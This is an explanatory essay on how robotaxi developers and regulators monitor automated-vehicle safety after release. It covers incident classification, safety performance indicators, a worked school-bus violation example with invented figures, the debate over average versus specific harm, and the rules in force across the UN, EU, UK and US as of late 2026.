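Classifying an incident wrongly can leave a weakness in the whole fleet. If the company blames a connector for a failure caused by spray, it will repair one car and close the case.

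The classification also affects how the company estimates the chance of a recurrence. For random hardware faults, it can use a failure rate per hour. For a functional insufficiency, it needs to know how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the car then fails:

violations per encounter = share of encounters with the triggering condition × chance of failure in that condition

No such formula works for attacks, because an attacker chooses when the condition occurs.

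Suppose the car failed to stop for a school bus because of spray. The software recognises the bus's signals by their flashing, and at dusk the spray blurred them so that they looked like ordinary tail lights. To confirm this, engineers can replay the recording without the spray, then with the spray but in midday light. If the car stops in both versions, the triggering condition is the combination of spray and dim light.

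Locating the insufficiency is harder when one network does the whole driving task. At a UN working group in October 2026, Japan said that such end-to-end systems give limited visibility into their decisions, and that it is hard to reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A company with an end-to-end system might show by experiment that spray at dusk causes the failure without learning what is wrong inside the network. It could still retrain the network, but it would have less reason to expect the repair to work in slightly different rain.

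While the engineers work on a repair, the company can keep its cars away from school routes when it rains at dusk, or make them drive more slowly there. Once the repair is made, the engineers should test the original scene and similar ones, such as scenes with heavier rain, oncoming headlights, a partly hidden bus, or an ambulance whose lights flash at a different rate. They also need to test for the opposite error, because a car that stops for every delivery van with its hazard lights on may cause rear-end collisions. Some of the test scenes should be new to the engineers who made the repair, so that they cannot tune the software to pass them.

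After the release, the company has to decide which of its old evidence still counts. The school-bus claim needs 30,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 15 weeks to collect at 2,000 a week. A company that updates its software every month collects fewer than 9,000 encounters with each version, and even 9,000 without a violation would only support a limit of about 3.3 violations per 10,000. It therefore has to count encounters from earlier versions, on the argument that most updates don't affect how the car behaves near school buses. But an update can have unexpected effects, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses.

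### What the standards require after release

A developer that follows UL 4600 has to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer has to act. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether the assumptions behind the claims still hold. Monitoring inside the car has a different purpose. For example, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of a vehicle's hardware and software as it drives. This kind of monitor can stop a car when a sensor is failing, but it may not detect a problem when a car with working hardware and software passes a stopped school bus.

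Indicators can also fail. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often leave unstated how an indicator contributes to safety, and proposes "meta-SPIs" to check whether indicators perform as expected. For example, if a car has to recognise a school bus before it records an encounter, the buses it misses will be absent from its counts of both violations and encounters, so an indicator based on those counts will look better as detection gets worse. A meta-indicator could compare the car's count with recordings from the buses' cameras.

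ISO 21448 has similar requirements for the operation phase. The developer has to set up field monitoring before release, then look for hazards, triggering conditions and kinds of misuse that its earlier analysis missed. It also has to watch for changes in the surroundings, since new traffic rules or a sudden increase in electric scooters can make a specification inadequate. If the risk is unreasonable, the developer has to reduce it, with an immediate restriction if necessary.

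ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that ISO published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI components of road vehicles. For the period after release, it mainly adds guidance on data. Developers should check whether road conditions still resemble those in their training and test data, and feed examples from the field back into development. When they retrain a model, they have to renew the relevant safety evidence, because training it on more examples of rain may also change how it behaves in dry weather.

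Developers can use lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, or leading ones, such as near misses and short following distances. Leading indicators provide data sooner, but only help if they are related to actual harm. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested several on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832. Both seem useful, but the data come from ordinary human drivers. An automated car that brakes faster than a person might safely follow at a distance that would be dangerous for a human, so its developer would have to test again how these indicators relate to crashes.

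### A worked indicator with invented numbers

The invented safety case allows at most 1 violation per 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses. Suppose that the fleet has 20,000 encounters after release and commits 6 violations. If the claim were true, the expected number would be 2 at most. If violations occur independently, the chance of 6 or more is then no higher than:

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

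A fleet operating right at the limit would have about a 1.7% chance of producing a record at least this bad. This is not the probability that the claim is true. The observed rate is 3 per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 6.5. Since even the lower end is above the limit, the claim needs revision.

The company also has to choose how many violations should trigger a review. Waiting for 6 would avoid most false alarms but miss many real problems:

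| True violations per 10,000 | Expected in 20,000 encounters | Chance of 4 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (at the limit) | 2 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 57% | 21% |
| 3 | 6 | 85% | 55% |

If the true rate were double the limit, a threshold of 6 would miss it about four times in five. A threshold of 4 would catch it more than half the time, but would also raise a false alarm in about one period in seven. The lower threshold is better for starting a review, because a child may die if a problem is missed, while a false alarm only takes up some engineering time. The company can require stronger evidence before concluding that the claim is false.

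Suppose the engineers find that all 6 violations happened in rain at dusk, when the cars had only 200 of their 20,000 encounters. The failure rate in those conditions is 3%, 300 times the limit. Keeping the cars off school routes when it rains at dusk would remove 1% of the encounters and, on this record, all the violations.

The revised claim, which excludes rain at dusk, would still not have enough support. With no violations in the remaining 19,800 encounters, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1.5 per 10,000, above the 1 per 10,000 that the company promised. The engineers also chose which condition to exclude after seeing where the violations happened, so the rest of the record may look safer than it is. They need new encounters to test the revised claim.

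The company could instead raise its limit to 5 per 10,000. The indicator would then show no breach, although the cars would behave as before. Under UL 4600's definitions, this might be a legitimate revision if the company could justify the higher risk. Somebody who isn't responsible for keeping the service running should decide whether the justification is good enough.

### Whether a good average is enough

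The limit of 1 in 10,000 was arbitrary. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about how to set a real limit, and especially about whether causing less harm than human drivers makes a fleet acceptable.

Those who judge by total harm have a strong argument, because people will travel anyway, and every mile that a safer robotaxi doesn't drive may become a mile driven by a more dangerous human. In the previous invented example, a new fault raised a fleet's injury crashes from 0.8 to 0.9 per million miles, compared with 4 for human drivers. If the fleet drove two million miles a week, withdrawing it would prevent all its crashes, including one caused by the fault every five weeks. But human drivers who took over those miles would cause about six more injury crashes a week than the fleet.

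Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash found several failures beyond the company's own list, is among those who think a good average safety record is not a sufficient test, because it can excuse negligent driving. A person who has driven carefully for twenty years is still responsible if she runs a red light and hits somebody, and he sees no reason to give a computer credit for its good miles either. A good average also doesn't excuse a company that knows about a dangerous failure and lets it recur.

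An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another, as in these invented figures:

| Injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in vehicles | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The fleet reduces injuries by 60% overall but injures 50% more pedestrians than human drivers do. Most of the benefit goes to people in vehicles, and pedestrians never agreed to the added risk.

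The two positions often lead to the same decision because a company seldom has to choose between running the whole fleet and withdrawing it. In the school-bus example, it could keep its cars away from schools at certain times. If human drivers take over those miles, the restriction reduces total injuries only if it covers less than about 3% of the fleet's driving:

0.1 ÷ (4 − 0.8) ≈ 3.1%

The numerator is the fault's injury crashes per million miles, and the denominator is the number of additional injury crashes per million miles that human drivers cause. If the restriction covered less than 3% of the driving, both sides should favour it. If it covered 10%, somebody who looked only at total harm would keep the cars running until the repair was ready, while somebody who shared Koopman's view would restrict them to protect the children. More mileage data can't resolve that disagreement.

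A sensible rule would use both tests. There is no good case for allowing a fleet on the road if it is worse than human drivers overall, but a company that passes this test should still have to correct specific dangers it knows about. American defect law already works roughly this way, since Waymo had to recall its cars over school buses and closed lanes regardless of its overall crash rate. The hardest cases are those in which a restriction would lead to more injuries. In those cases, a regulator should at least require the company to publish the comparison of injuries with and without the restriction.

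### The developers' approach

The safety cases that developers describe in public rely on more than an average. In its 2020 paper, Waymo explains that it decides for each operational design domain whether it is ready to deploy, using the results of all its safety methods and engineering judgement. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021 whose five main claims are that its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The "resilient" claim covers misuse and attacks, and incidents formally enter the argument under "continuously improving".

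This approach has advantages over a fixed test. A safety case requires a company to explain why its car should cope with streets where nobody has tested it, whereas a test on a known track can be made easy to pass. The developer has the sensor recordings, the software and the engineers who understand both, so it can often find and correct a weakness faster than any regulator. It also has a strong motive to do so, since a single incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian led the company to withdraw its entire driverless fleet.

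The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument, chooses the thresholds and judges the evidence, most of which outsiders never see. Waymo's review process approved the June 2026 repair for construction zones, but the company's cars were driving into closed lanes again by October. This shows why somebody outside the company should be able to examine the evidence behind a claim. It doesn't show that the process was careless, because no review catches everything.

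### Which rules are in force

By late November 2026, most of the major jurisdictions had adopted some rules for monitoring automated vehicles after release, but several of these rules had yet to take effect:

| Rules | Status | Main duties after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before 30 January 2027 | Continuous monitoring and reporting of safety-relevant events |
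| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; takes effect only through national law | Much the same |
| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; amended in March 2026 | Immediate, one-month and yearly reports |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Monitoring by the government and independent incident investigations |
| US federal rules | In force | Crash reports and recalls, but no required safety case |
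| California's 2026 regulations | Adopted; phasing in | Reports of collisions, system failures, immobilisations and hard braking |

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules, one for each of the two agreements that countries belong to. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a safety case, continuous monitoring and a device that records safety-relevant data. The car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds, though authorities could demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. As a Japanese representative told the forum, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring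 than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation enters into force after that period unless more than a fifth of them object. It will still need further work, because some of its requirements have no matching provisions for assessing them, according to a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The international motoring federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

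The EU already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Read literally, this definition is about average risk, so fewer injuries to passengers could offset more injuries to pedestrians. But the regulation also requires tests of specific abilities, including responses to traffic officers and to roadworks marked with cones, two situations that later led to Waymo recalls.

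Manufacturers must report certain serious collisions without delay. They have a month to report several other problems that need a remedy, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. Their yearly report also covers user errors, cybersecurity and tampering, so the regulation separates causes much as the engineering standards do. The yearly report must show that the cars perform consistently with the assessment made before they went on sale, so the authority can check the safety case against experience.

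The 2026 changes mainly concern how many driverless vehicles can be registered. The EU has allowed these vehicles since 2022 under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Robotaxis remain under the limit, and the reporting duties are unchanged.

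The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to type-approval law. Its duty to report serious incidents, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, doesn't apply directly to a type-approved car's driving system. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including accuracy and robustness, when writing new vehicle rules. A robotaxi company in Europe must therefore follow the reporting deadlines in the type-approval regulation.

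The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard at that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than the human average. The government will have to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its findings, and special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information, to address the kind of conduct California accused Cruise of. Most of this depends on further regulations, so the full system is not yet operating.

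**United States.** Federal law currently lets a company operate without showing anyone a safety case, and relies instead on NHTSA's crash-reporting order and on recalls. The UN rules do not change American law automatically, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy them. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and monitoring after deployment. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

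California has more direct control because companies need its permission to operate. Its ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that the state can itself narrow a car's ODD and require evidence of a repair before widening it again.

A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would be recorded differently under each system. The federal crash-reporting order would not require a report, although the company might later have to file a recall. California would learn of the violation within days if a police officer saw it and issued a notice. Under the EU's rules, the manufacturer would include the event in its yearly report, or report it within a month if the manufacturer changed the software to remove a newly discovered, unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must give the yearly figures per kilometre or per hour of driving, which would provide the exposure data missing from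 American federal reports. But to test whether the cars stay within a limit of 1 violation in 10,000 encounters, the authority would still have to ask how many school buses they had met.
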